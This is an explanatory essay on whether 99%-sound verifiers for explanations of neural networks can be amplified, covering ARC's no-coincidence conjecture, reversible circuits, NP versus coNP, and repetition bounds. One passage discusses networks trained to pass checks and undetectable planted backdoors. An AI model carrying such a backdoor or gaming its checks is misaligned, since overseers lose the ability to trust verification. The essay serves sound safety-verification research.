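# Can weak guarantees for explanations of neural networks be amplified into strong ones?

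## What a weak guarantee about a neural network is

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. An automatic training process sets the weights, which are the numbers used in that arithmetic, and in general nobody can tell from the weights what the network will do on a new input. Testing covers only the inputs someone has tried. For other inputs, we need an argument based on the weights and a way to check that the argument is good. A guarantee about such a check is weak if it allows a noticeable error, say 1%, and strong if the error it allows is too small to matter. Amplification is any construction that turns a weak guarantee into one with a much smaller error.

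Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require, has several constructions that turn weak guarantees into strong ones, many from work on randomised algorithms and cryptography. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group working on the theory of AI safety, looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do and for procedures to check those explanations. Whether such a check can be strengthened from 99% to 99.9999% depends heavily on what the 99% is a percentage of.

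### A circuit that should never output FALSE

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* contains an example small enough to illustrate all the definitions. It is a Boolean circuit C, a network whose wires carry TRUE or FALSE and whose nodes are AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight inputs feed two trees of seven AND and OR gates each, with NOT gates on some of the wires, and a final OR gate combines the trees' outputs. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on every input that anyone tries. Suppose a FALSE output would switch off a cooling pump, so the people installing the circuit want to be sure that C(x) = TRUE for every input x. This yes-or-no statement about the circuit is called a *property*.

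With eight inputs, they can try all 2⁸ = 256 cases. A circuit with 128 inputs would have about 3 × 10³⁸ cases, too many for any computer to try. But this circuit's structure makes the search unnecessary. The bottom half has the same layout as the top half, with ANDs and ORs swapped. Each input wire has a NOT in exactly one half, and each later wire has a NOT in both halves or in neither. By De Morgan's laws (the negation of "A and B" is "not A or not B"), the bottom half therefore computes the exact negation of the top half. The final OR joins the two halves, so its output is always TRUE. Confirming this means checking 23 small facts: 15 about pairs of wires, seven about pairs of gates and one about the final OR. The same design with 128 inputs requires checking 383 such facts.

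An *explanation*, written π, is a string offered as a reason to accept that the property holds. Here π could be as short as "the halves mirror each other, position by position". In general, an explanation doesn't have to be short or readable by humans. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers explanations of up to 175 billion parameters, the size of the language model GPT-3.

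A *verifier*, written V, is an efficient algorithm that reads the circuit and the explanation, and accepts or rejects. "Efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the circuit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* traces this convention to Cobham and Edmonds in 1965, and lists oddities such as counting a running time of n¹⁰⁰⁰ as efficient. ARC argues that having a verifier makes finding an explanation a well-posed search, with a target that a computer can evaluate.

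A useful verifier is both complete and sound. *Completeness* means that whenever the property holds, some explanation makes V accept. *Soundness* means that when the property fails, V rarely or never accepts, whatever explanation it receives. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. The mirror check is sound and fast, but incomplete. For example, a circuit built entirely from OR gates, with input 1 in one half and its negation in the other, also outputs TRUE on every input, but the check doesn't accept it because its halves do not mirror each other. Trying every input is both complete and sound, but takes exponential time.

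### One bad input against all inputs

If the circuit is unsafe, a single input that makes it output FALSE proves it. The question "does this circuit ever output FALSE?" is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, checkable proofs. Safety is a claim about every input, and unless the circuit has something like the mirror structure, no short proof of it is evident. The question "is this circuit always TRUE?" is in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs, because one bad input proves the "no".

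The same asymmetry holds for networks that compute with real numbers. Many of them use the ReLU operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that deciding whether such a network can reach a given set of outputs is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in NP, even with one hidden layer and one output. Proving that the problem is in NP requires showing that a bad input can serve as a short proof. An earlier argument by Katz and colleagues overlooked that an input made of real numbers might need infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange showed that if a bad input exists, then one with a manageable number of digits exists too.

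Wurm (2026) explains in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that the opposite question, whether a ReLU network's output always stays inside an allowed range, is coNP-complete. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves coNP-hardness for networks with one hidden layer and a single output that must stay below a limit.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves a hardness result for networks that an adversary picks and that then have random noise added to every weight. Unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP, no verifier that is always right can run in polynomial time on average over the noise. Under that assumption, the hard cases do not all depend on exact weights. Because an adversary picks the network before the noise is added, the theorem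 leaves open how hard typical trained networks are to verify.

If an efficient verifier were complete and perfectly sound for all circuits, with explanations of polynomial length, every true coNP claim would have a short checkable proof, and NP would equal coNP. Complexity theorists generally expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P, the class of problems with efficient solutions, differs from NP (University of Washington introduction to proof complexity). Whether P differs from NP was still an open question on 25 November 2026 (Maier 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). Since such a verifier probably doesn't exist, it makes sense to ask for less than perfect soundness.

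### What the 99% ranges over

A damaged version of the circuit shows what faults "sound 99% of the time" can allow. Suppose all seven gates in the top half are ANDs with no NOTs, so the top half is TRUE only when all eight inputs are. Its correct mirror has seven ORs and a NOT on every input wire, but the damaged bottom half is missing the NOT on input 1. When input 1 is FALSE and the other seven are TRUE, both halves give FALSE and the pump stops. None of the other 255 input combinations causes this failure.

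Suppose next that the verifier has time to check only 22 of the 23 facts, and it chooses which one to skip at random after the circuit has arrived. It then accepts the damaged circuit only if it skips the faulty wire, which happens with probability 1/23. Every unsafe circuit has at least one false fact, so the verifier wrongly accepts any given unsafe circuit with probability at most 1/23. In the version with 128 inputs, this bound falls to 1/383, so the verifier rejects each unsafe circuit with probability above 99%. These probabilities are over *the verifier's own random choices*.

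*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls this soundness: for every question and every prover, however powerful, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the soundness error. The guarantee holds however the circuit was made, provided its maker cannot predict the coin tosses. Such guarantees also exist for circuits with no mirror in them. A verifier that can question a prover over many rounds can check any claim that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory. Trying inputs one after another is such a computation, because it can reuse the same memory for each input. The difficulty is that the theory lets the prover have unlimited computing power.

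Suppose instead that the verifier always skips the same fact, the one about input 1. It does the same amount of work, but its check is no longer random. Suppose also that we draw circuits of this shape at random, tossing a coin for every gate and every possible NOT. The probability that all 22 checked facts hold by luck is 2⁻²², about one in four million. This is easily a *99%-sound verifier*, meaning that at least 99% of *randomly drawn circuits* have no explanation it would accept. Yet it accepts the damaged circuit every time it runs. The damaged circuit is a *false positive*, a circuit that lacks the property but has an explanation the verifier accepts. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* conjectures that a verifier with this kind of soundness, and with completeness for every circuit, exists for a related property.

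A percentage can also range over *the inputs to one fixed network*. The damaged circuit gives the right output on 255 of its 256 inputs, or 99.6%, so "correct on at least 99% of inputs" is true of it, but the property still fails. Amit and colleagues give the example of a student who gets the answer 42 to an algebra question from a language model that scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. The score is an average over questions, so it doesn't guarantee that the answer to his question is right.

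These promises are easy to confuse because they share the same number. Any unsafe circuit has at most a one-in-23 chance of getting past the random-skip verifier. The fixed-skip verifier is always wrong on a few circuits and right on the rest. The statement about inputs is not about explanations, and it allows for the network to fail.

### How sure, and of what

A guarantee from random testing gives a bound on the error rate and a level of confidence that the bound holds. For example, someone who tests the damaged circuit on many random inputs might report, with 99.9% confidence, that at most 1% of inputs give FALSE. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) has a typical theorem of this form, in which the verifier gets a predictor within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Here ε measures how good the result is, and δ controls the probability that the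 procedure fails.

Reducing δ towards zero does not change ε. We can be almost certain that at most 1% of the inputs are bad, and the pump will still stop when a bad one arrives. The extreme case is what ARC calls the trivial proof, which shows that a network is at least 0% accurate. This is completely certain but useless. So when a method is said to raise 99% to 99.9999%, it matters whether it reduced ε or δ.

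### Rare failures and networks selected to pass

A network that handles ten million requests a day and fails on one in a million fails ten times a day. That matters little if the failure is a misspelt word, but ARC has in mind failures that would be dangerous even once. One way it hopes to use explanations is to estimate such tail risks, meaning the probability of very rare and very bad outputs.

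The other reason concerns where the network came from. The verifier that always skips input 1 has an error rate of less than one in four million, but somebody who keeps drawing random circuits until one passes needs only about four million draws, which a computer can easily do. Half of the circuits found this way will be unsafe, because the verifier has confirmed 22 facts and the remaining one is equally likely to be true or false. So a verifier can have a tiny error rate over random circuits and still be wrong about half of the circuits that pass, which are the ones people install.

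Training is also a search, and a far more effective one than drawing networks at random. If the designers keep only networks that pass a check, or train directly towards passing it, a guarantee about random networks may no longer apply to the one they end up with. For this reason, ARC expects to develop the explanation in parallel with training, so that it can account for how training shaped the model, including any backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off). The problem is worse if someone plants a backdoor deliberately. Wurm discusses a result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a person can do this so well that no efficient test can tell the network from an honestly trained one.

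### Amplifying soundness and amplifying hardness

*Soundness amplification* turns a verifier into another verifier for the same property that errs less often. The textbook method is to repeat a randomized test. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prover who claims that two graphs, diagrams of points and links, are different even after relabelling the points. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs are the same up to relabelling, the prover can only guess, and is right half the time. Independent rounds make that error as small as one likes, and the protocols in the paper's benchmark have a soundness error of at most 2⁻²³, about one in eight million. A deterministic 99%-sound verifier gives the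 same answer every time, so raising its 99% requires a different method. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* does this only with an extra assumption.

*Hardness amplification* turns a problem into a harder one. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008), a survey that covers the subject, pairs a problem with a probability distribution over its *instances*, such as the particular circuits or formulas the question is asked about. It measures hardness by the share of instances on which every efficient algorithm must fail. Suppose every efficient algorithm gets at least 1% of the instances of some yes-or-no problem L wrong. Hardness amplification uses L to build a new problem L′ on which every efficient algorithm is wrong nearly half the time. The share can't be forced above half, because tossing a coin gives the right answer half the time. O'Donnell showed that,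 for problems in NP, all degrees of hardness from a small polynomial fraction of failures up to almost one half are essentially equivalent as assumptions.

Cryptographers use these theorems to get hard problems, but the proofs are usually by contradiction. They start with an efficient algorithm for L′ that does slightly better than guessing, and use it to construct an efficient algorithm that solves L on more than 99% of its instances, which contradicts the assumption that L is hard. The construction itself doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is also a way to turn a weak solver for L′ into a strong solver for L.

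The recipe requires a weak solver for L′, the harder problem, so a solver that is only good on 99% of L is not enough. The proof also concerns solvers, which work out the answer themselves, and it needs further work before it applies to verifiers. A verifier receives its explanation from someone else, and 99%-soundness requires that for most circuits no acceptable string exists, including strings that no efficient algorithm would find.

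## The conjecture that a 99% verifier exists

ARC's case for a 99%-sound verifier starts with the question of why mathematicians feel sure of statements that nobody has proved. *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (Gowers, 2023) discusses the example of π. Mathematicians are confident that π is *normal*, meaning roughly that each digit makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. They have no proof, and can't even rule out that from some point on all the digits are 0s and 1s. But the first 62.8 trillion digits show no bias. Gowers argues that a bias would need a reason, and that almost any reason he can imagine would have produced a visible bias within the first million digits.

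He generalises this into the *no-coincidence principle*: when "an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics", there is a reason for it. For instance, e^(π√163) lies within a trillionth of a whole number, which should almost never happen with numbers built like this at random. The reason, from number theory, is that it equals a sum whose first two terms are the whole numbers 640320³ and 744, and whose remaining terms are tiny.

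A reason in this sense need not be a proof. ARC gives the example of Chebyshev's bias. Primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have an informal explanation for this, but when ARC wrote in February 2025, the only proof relied on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Gowers applies his principle only to sufficiently natural statements, and he supports it with mathematical experience. ARC wanted a version that also covers artificial statements and is precise enough to refute.

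### The conjecture in full

The AND and OR gates of the pump circuit lose information. If an AND gate outputs FALSE, we can't tell which of its inputs was FALSE. ARC's conjecture is about *reversible circuits*, in which every gate is a one-to-one map, so the output always determines the input. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three wires and flips the third bit exactly when the first two are both 1. A reversible circuit therefore permutes the bit strings of a given length.

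Take a reversible circuit C on 3n bits. Call an input a *hit* if it ends in n zeros and C turns it into an output that also ends in n zeros. The circuit has property P if it has no hits. ARC formulated its *computational no-coincidence conjecture* about this property in 2023, and Eric Neyman published it for ARC in February 2025. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a circuit C and an explanation π, meets two conditions:

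- For every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept.

Neyman suspects that the explanations could be very short, with a length almost proportional to the size of the circuit.

Neyman proposes drawing a random circuit with n² layers of n gates each. Each layer assigns the 3n wires to its gates at random, three to a gate, and each gate is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one maps on three bits. He thinks the details probably matter little as long as the circuit is deep enough to mix its inputs well. But the choice of gates can matter. Toffoli gates never change a string of zeros, so in a circuit built only from them, the all-zeros input is a hit. P would then fail for every such circuit, and a verifier that rejects everything would meet both conditions.

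### Why having no hits is a coincidence

An input that ends in n zeros has 2n free bits, so there are 2²ⁿ such inputs. If C behaved like a completely random shuffle, each of them would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of being a hit. On average C would have 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ hits. Treating the inputs as independent, the chance that it has none is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ exp(−2ⁿ).

With n = 10, there are about a million inputs and 1,024 expected hits, and the chance of having none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

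For large n the true probability is much higher than this estimate, because the structure of some circuits guarantees P. For example, the circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones, so it has no hits, and the probability of drawing it at random is tiny but still far above exp(−2ⁿ). The estimate is of how often P should occur *by luck*. ARC infers that a circuit with P almost certainly has structure that accounts for it, and conjectures that a short explanation can express enough of this structure to satisfy V.

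The estimate assumes that random circuits behave like random shuffles. Gowers conjectured that sufficiently long random reversible circuits are *pseudorandom*, meaning that nobody who can only feed in inputs and read outputs could efficiently tell them from random shuffles. (Canetti, Chamon and colleagues say in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing* that the conjecture is only implicit in his 1996 paper.) The conjecture was still wide open in October 2026, as Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba (2026) point out in *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes*, and proving it would also prove that P differs from NP. They add that a related conjecture has failed. It held that a composition of simple reversible rounds must be pseudorandom if it makes every four inputs behave almost independently.

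Pseudorandomness against efficient observers wouldn't show that P is rare anyway. An observer who tries a feasible number of inputs almost never finds a hit, even when 2ⁿ hits exist, so a random shuffle with no hits would also pass as random.

A weaker property is enough to show that P is rare. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He et al., 2025) proves that in circuits of moderate depth with a fixed layout of gates, the outputs for any k different inputs are almost independent. For k = 2, this means the number of hits has a mean of about 2ⁿ and a variance of at most about 2ⁿ. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance of no hits by the variance divided by the square of the mean, which is about 2⁻ⁿ. This bound is much weaker than exp(−2ⁿ), but it makes P exponentially rare without any unproved conjecture. Neyman's circuits are wired slightly differently, with wires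 reassigned to gates in each layer, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

The rarity of P also settles an ambiguity about which circuits the 99% refers to. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, which raises the 99% under an extra assumption, takes the percentage over random circuits that lack P, while Neyman takes it over all random circuits. Jacob Hilton of ARC notes that the two versions are equivalent if the share of circuits with P tends to zero. If it didn't, he adds, having P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence and ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture.

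### Versions that ARC tried first

ARC tried counting triangles before it turned to circuits. Its random graphs have three groups of n points, and each pair of points from different groups is joined with a probability of about 1/√n. A triangle is three points, one from each group, that are all joined to each other. The mean and variance of the number of triangles are both of order n^1.5, so the standard deviation is of order n^0.75. ARC called it an outrageous coincidence for a graph to have at least about n^(1.75+ε) triangles, for some fixed ε > 0. That is about n^(1+ε) standard deviations above the mean. If the count followed a bell curve, the chance of such an excess would tend to zero even when multiplied by the number of possible graphs, 2^(3n²).

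In this setting the no-coincidence principle is a theorem. There is a verifier that accepts every large enough graph with that many triangles, given a suitable explanation, while the probability that a random graph has any explanation the verifier would accept tends to zero. The verifier has to run in linear time, because with polynomial time it could count the triangles.

A proof can use linear algebra. We write the links between each pair of groups as a table of 0s and 1s, and subtract the average density from every entry. So large an excess of triangles means that, in at least one table, the rows and columns can be weighted so that the entries add up to far more than they could in a random table. The explanation is that set of weights, and V can check it in one pass over the links.

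Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to permanents, sums over a matrix that are extremely hard to compute exactly. ARC concluded that these settings were too limited for it to learn much from them. Circuits can express far more, including statements such as Goldbach's conjecture.

The first circuit version was about ordinary Boolean circuits with n inputs and one output. The surprising property was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input, as the pump circuit does. ARC rejected this version for two reasons. One was that a verifier could succeed without any explanation, by trying 100 inputs and accepting if every output is 1. A circuit with the property always passes this test, and one that behaves like a random function passes with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But passing would only show that the circuit outputs 1 on most inputs.

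The other problem was that random Boolean circuits do not behave like random functions. If a layer of AND and OR gates gives the same values for two inputs, every later layer does too. More inputs therefore merge with each added layer, and under some natural ways of sampling deep circuits, most circuits compute a constant, so it is not surprising when one always outputs 1.

ARC next considered circuits with 2n inputs and n outputs that never output a string of n zeros. A random function would produce the all-zeros string on about 2ⁿ of its 2²ⁿ inputs, but finding one of them takes about 2ⁿ tries, so the sampling verifier would wrongly accept nearly every random circuit. The merging problem remained, so ARC switched to reversible circuits, whose gates never merge two inputs. Neyman acknowledges that a cleverer sampling verifier might make this version trivial too, in which case ARC would revise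 it.

### What changes between 99% and 100%

A perfectly sound V would make NP equal coNP, just as a perfect verifier for the always-TRUE property would. ARC shows this with a short reduction from *circuit satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether a Boolean circuit D outputs 1 on at least one input. Let D have n inputs. Build a reversible circuit C′ that takes three strings x, y and z, each of n bits, and follows this rule:

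- If D(x) = 1, output (x, y, z) unchanged.
- If D(x) = 0, output (x, y, z̄), where z̄ is z with every bit flipped.

Applying the rule twice restores the original input, so C′ is reversible. Now consider the inputs on which z is all zeros. If D(x) = 1, the output still ends in n zeros, and the input is a hit. If D(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones, and it is not. So C′ has no hits exactly when D never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote has this the wrong way round, with P true when D is satisfiable, but its construction gives the version here.)

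Deciding whether a circuit never outputs 1 is coNP-complete, so deciding P is coNP-hard. A perfectly sound V would therefore put every coNP problem in NP. Conversely, if NP equalled coNP, a perfectly sound V would exist, because P is in coNP (a single counterexample disproves it).

ARC's researchers think the 100% version is false because they share the general view that NP and coNP differ. They believe the 99% version because nearly all random objects look random, with only a few exceptions. In a long random string of bits, for example, the share of 0s is almost certainly between 49.9% and 50.1%, and there is almost certainly no very long stretch in which 0s and 1s alternate. Similarly, V could start by accepting any circuit whose mix of gates is very unusual. Some of these circuits will lack P, but they are so rare that accepting them barely raises V's error rate. Unlike a perfect verifier,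 V only needs to recognise structure that *could* produce P, not determine whether it does.

Neyman gives an example in which V has to accept some circuits that lack P. In it, a reversible circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and has no discernible structure on the other 2n. The first n bits don't affect the others, so when the last n input bits are zero, only the middle n matter. Each of the 2ⁿ possible settings of those bits has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing a hit, so we expect one hit on average. The chance of no hits, which is what P requires, is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ) ≈ 1/e, or about 37%. V must be able to accept every circuit of this kind that has P. These circuits may have nothing else in common that distinguishes them from the ones that lack P, so Neyman argues that leaving the first n bits unchanged should be enough for V to accept. The other 63% are then false positives, which are rare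 overall only because random circuits almost never leave n bits unchanged.

### How small an error amounts to no error

A small enough bound on the probability of false positives rules them out, because there are only finitely many circuits of a given size. Suppose there are N circuits, all equally likely, and V has false positives with probability at most δ. A single false positive would contribute 1/N to that probability. So if δ is less than 1/N, there are none, and V is perfectly sound at that size.

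With n = 100 and Neyman's layers, a circuit has 300 wires and 10,000 layers of 100 gates, or a million gates in total. Specifying the map that each gate computes takes about 15.3 bits, or 15.3 million bits for the whole circuit. Specifying how each layer splits the 300 wires into 100 groups of three takes another 1,258 bits per layer, or 12.6 million bits in total. There are therefore about 2^(27.9 million) equally likely circuits.

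| Permitted error | Number of false positives allowed at n = 100 |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 2^(27.9 million − 7) |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (that is, 2⁻ⁿ) | about 2^(27.9 million − 100) |
| below 2^(−27.9 million) | none |

An error rate of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is so low that someone drawing a billion random circuits a second since the Big Bang would not expect to have seen a single false positive. But it barely reduces the exponent in the table. To get from 1% to a perfect verifier, the error has to halve about 27.9 million times, and it reaches 2⁻¹⁰⁰ after only 93 halvings. For general n, the number of bits needed to describe a circuit grows like n³ log n, so the gap between an error of 2⁻ⁿ and a perfect verifier widens as n grows.

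Neyman has called the 99% a "kind-of lazy way" of avoiding the question of how small the error can get. He suspects that the 1% could be replaced by an error exponentially small in n. By the count above, a verifier with that error would still be far from implying that NP equals coNP. It would also easily allow for the false positives that he considers unavoidable. At n = 100, a circuit leaves the first hundred wires unchanged whenever each of the roughly 705,000 gates that touch them does nothing, which has a probability of about 2^(−11 million). If V has to accept most circuits of this kind, its error can't fall much below that, which is still far larger than 2^(−27.9 million).

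He also suspects that V could reach any error ε if its running time or the length of π may depend on ε, perhaps exponentially in 1/ε. Hilton, too, finds a version with exponential dependence plausible. This guarantee would be much weaker, because if the running time grows like 2^(1/ε), polynomial time only brings the error down to about 1/log n, and an error of 2⁻ⁿ would take 2^(2ⁿ) steps. Neyman's two guesses both come without proof. They are compatible, but only the one about exponentially small error would make V highly reliable in a feasible amount of time.

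### Could a circuit have P for no reason?

Neyman says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One objection is that many mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than the calculation that confirms them. For example, a small program may stop after exactly 100 steps, and nobody expects a deeper reason. Proof theory also has examples of true statements whose shortest proofs are astronomically long. Gowers can exclude such cases as unnatural, but ARC can't, because its conjecture covers every circuit with property P.

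ARC replies by comparing how unlikely a coincidence is with how many opportunities it had to occur. If it takes ten bits to specify a possibility, there are 1,024 such possibilities, and if each comes true 1% of the time, about ten will come true by chance. The principle only applies when the number of opportunities is far too small to explain the coincidence. For P, chance alone should produce about N × exp(−2ⁿ) circuits without hits. At n = 100, N is 2^(27.9 million), while exp(−2ⁿ) is 2 to the power of about −1.8 × 10³⁰, so we should expect none.

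In the same calculation with Neyman's layers, the expected number of lucky circuits is huge at n = 10 and only falls below one at n = 16. So the argument concerns large n, where nobody can list all the circuits to check. ARC sampled small reversible circuits with P and could immediately see the structure responsible for it. That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the structure of large circuits always fits into a short explanation.

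I find the reply convincing against the idea that circuits have P by pure luck.

It is weaker against circuits whose structure is real but too complex to explain briefly or check in polynomial time.

Cryptographers build tangles of this kind on purpose. Canetti and colleagues propose using reversible circuits for *obfuscation*, which means rewriting a program to hide its workings without changing what it does. Someone could take a circuit that obviously has P and scramble it until it looks random. This is consistent with the conjecture, because π may record the original circuit and every step of the scrambling, and V can check those. But the conjecture implies only that an explanation exists, and finding it may be infeasible.

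Refuting the conjecture would be hard. If NP equalled coNP, a perfect verifier would exist and the conjecture would be true, so a refutation would prove that NP differs from coNP, and hence that P differs from NP. Just presenting a family of circuits with a proof that they all have the property P would not refute the conjecture either. That proof has a fixed length, so it could serve as the core of π for every circuit in the family, and V could check it. A refutation would have to show, less directly, that every verifier fails somewhere.

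The conjecture may also be impossible to prove. ARC thinks that, if true, it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because ARC expects that no proof can rule out a circuit that has P by chance. ARC still hopes to find a specific V that probably works.

Nobody had published a proof or a refutation of the conjecture by early December 2026. ARC has not worked directly on it for some time, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes an agenda built around the matching sampling principle instead. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie et al., 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model has disproved a strengthened form of that principle, but that result has no direct bearing on the no-coincidence conjecture.

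### A version for neural networks

Reversible circuits are very different from the networks ARC wants to explain. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) look for random neural networks that could replace these circuits. They draw the networks' weights from a normal distribution, as is usual before training, and ask when such a network behaves like a random function, with nearly independent outputs for different inputs.

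The answer depends on the *activation function* σ, the function that each unit applies to its input. Dunbar and Aaronson scale the weights so that signals stay the same size from layer to layer, and track the correlation k between the signals that two different inputs produce. In a very wide network, each layer turns k into a new correlation that depends only on k and σ. If k is 0, the new correlation is the square of σ's average divided by the average of σ², with both averages taken over a standard normal distribution. So uncorrelated signals stay uncorrelated only if σ averages to zero. The paper proves that, for a nonlinear σ, correlations shrink exponentially with depth if σ averages to zero and otherwise settle at a positive value.

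Tanh, an S-shaped curve symmetric about zero, meets the condition, but ReLU doesn't because it is never negative. One layer of ReLU turns a correlation of 0 between two inputs into 1/π, or about 0.32, and further layers push it towards 1, until the network represents all inputs almost identically. A similar merging spoiled ARC's Boolean circuits. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU's output fixes this by making its average zero.

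The theorem requires very wide networks. It relies on an approximation that ignores the smaller effects of finite width, and even under this approximation, a dependence of order 1/n remains in a network n units wide. For most activation functions, the width must grow exponentially with the depth to make the total dependence exponentially small in the depth. So a network of width n can have only about log n layers, and its outputs are independent up to an error that shrinks polynomially in n. For random reversible circuits of polynomial size, the error is exponentially small.

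Dunbar and Aaronson then state a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, width n and depth of order log n. Here a network has property P if none of the 2ⁿ inputs of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. As before, every network with P must have an explanation that V accepts, and 99% of random networks must have none. They say they are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true.

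The numbers in this version need adjusting because P doesn't look rare. Each input gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the 2ⁿ inputs produce one such output on average. If the outputs behave almost independently, about 37% of random networks have P, as in Neyman's example of the circuit that leaves n bits alone. V would have to accept all of those networks, so it could not reject 99% of random networks. Requiring only the first n/2 outputs to be negative would fix this. The expected number of inputs meeting this condition would be 2^(n/2), and the chance of having none would drop to about exp(−2^(n/2)). This assumes that near-independence holds across all 2ⁿ inputs at once, which the theorem does not establish.

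## Repeating a check with fresh randomness

We can easily strengthen the pump circuit's random-skip verifier, which checks 22 of the 23 facts and chooses at random which one to skip. It accepts the damaged circuit with probability 1/23. If we run it twice, with a fresh random choice each time, and accept only if both runs accept, the damaged circuit is accepted only when both runs skip the faulty wire, which has probability 1/529. With five runs, the probability is about one in 6.4 million. Checking all 23 facts would be simpler here, but repetition also helps when a complete check would take too much computation.

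Suppose that if a circuit lacks the property, a verifier accepts it with probability at most s, whatever explanation the verifier receives. Then k independent runs all accept with probability at most sᵏ, so three runs reduce an error probability of 1% to one in a million. If the verifier always accepts a circuit that has the property when given a good explanation, all k runs will accept it too.

The calculation requires that each run use new coins and that nobody can adapt the circuit or the explanation to the coin tosses. It also covers a prover who answers questions and remembers earlier runs. The bound s holds in each run against every strategy, including those that use this memory, so the error bounds still multiply when the runs happen one after another. Running them side by side (parallel repetition) needs a separate analysis.

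### Majority votes

Some randomised checks also occasionally reject good circuits. If every run had to accept, a check that wrongly rejects a good circuit 1% of the time would have a 95% chance of rejecting it over 300 runs. The remedy is to accept the circuit if a majority of runs accept it.

Trevisan (2010), in *Computational Complexity Handout 4*, works this out for a check that is right with probability at least 2/3 on every instance. In k runs we expect at least 2k/3 right answers. The majority is wrong only if the number of right answers falls to k/2 or below, which is at least k/6 short of what we expect. The Chernoff bound limits the probability that a sum of k independent yes-or-no outcomes falls short of its expected value by εk to e^(−2ε²k). With ε = 1/6, this gives

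Pr[majority wrong] ≤ e^(−k/18).

So 249 runs reduce an error of one third to less than one in a million. By the same bound, a check that is right 99% of the time needs at most 29 runs, and one that is right 51% of the time needs about 69,000. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the check's advantage over a coin toss. Polynomially many runs are enough if the advantage shrinks only polynomially as instances get longer. An exponentially small advantage would take exponentially many runs to detect, and PP, the class of problems that allows such a small advantage, contains all of NP.

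### One set of coins for every instance

Once the error is small enough, one fixed sequence of coin tosses can work for every instance of a given length. Suppose the instances are strings of n bits, and repetition has reduced the error on each of them to at most 2^(−(n+1)). Imagine a table with a row for each of the 2ⁿ instances and a column for each possible sequence of coin tosses. In every row, at most a 2^(−(n+1)) fraction of the columns give a wrong answer. Even if no two rows share a bad column, at most 2ⁿ × 2^(−(n+1)) = 1/2 of the columns give a wrong answer in at least one row. Each remaining column is a sequence of coin tosses that gives the right answer on every n-bit instance.

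This is Adleman's argument, which turns a randomised algorithm into a deterministic one that is never wrong by storing one string of coin tosses for each instance length. If the original check is right two thirds of the time, this takes about 12.5 runs per bit of the instance. Trevisan points out that the proof shows only that a good string exists, and that we don't know how to find one efficiently. A random string is good with probability at least one half, but confirming this for a particular string would mean checking it against all 2ⁿ instances of length n.

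For a verifier that also reads an explanation, the coins have to work for every pair of circuit and explanation, so the error has to fall below 2 to the minus their combined length in bits. A random circuit at n = 100 takes 27.9 million bits to describe. If explanations are equally long, a verifier with a 1% error would need about 8.4 million runs, which is still polynomial in the size of the circuit. So repetition can raise a guarantee that holds for each circuit separately, over the verifier's own coins, from 99% to 100%.

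### Sampling one network

The simplest randomised check of a trained network is to run it on random inputs. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use. Then m independent random inputs all miss the failures with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. If we see no failures and want to be confident at level 1 − δ that the failure rate is below p, we need

m ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p.

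| Failure rate to rule out | Samples for 99% confidence | Samples for confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 2,062 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 46,000 | about 207,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 4.6 million | about 20.7 million |
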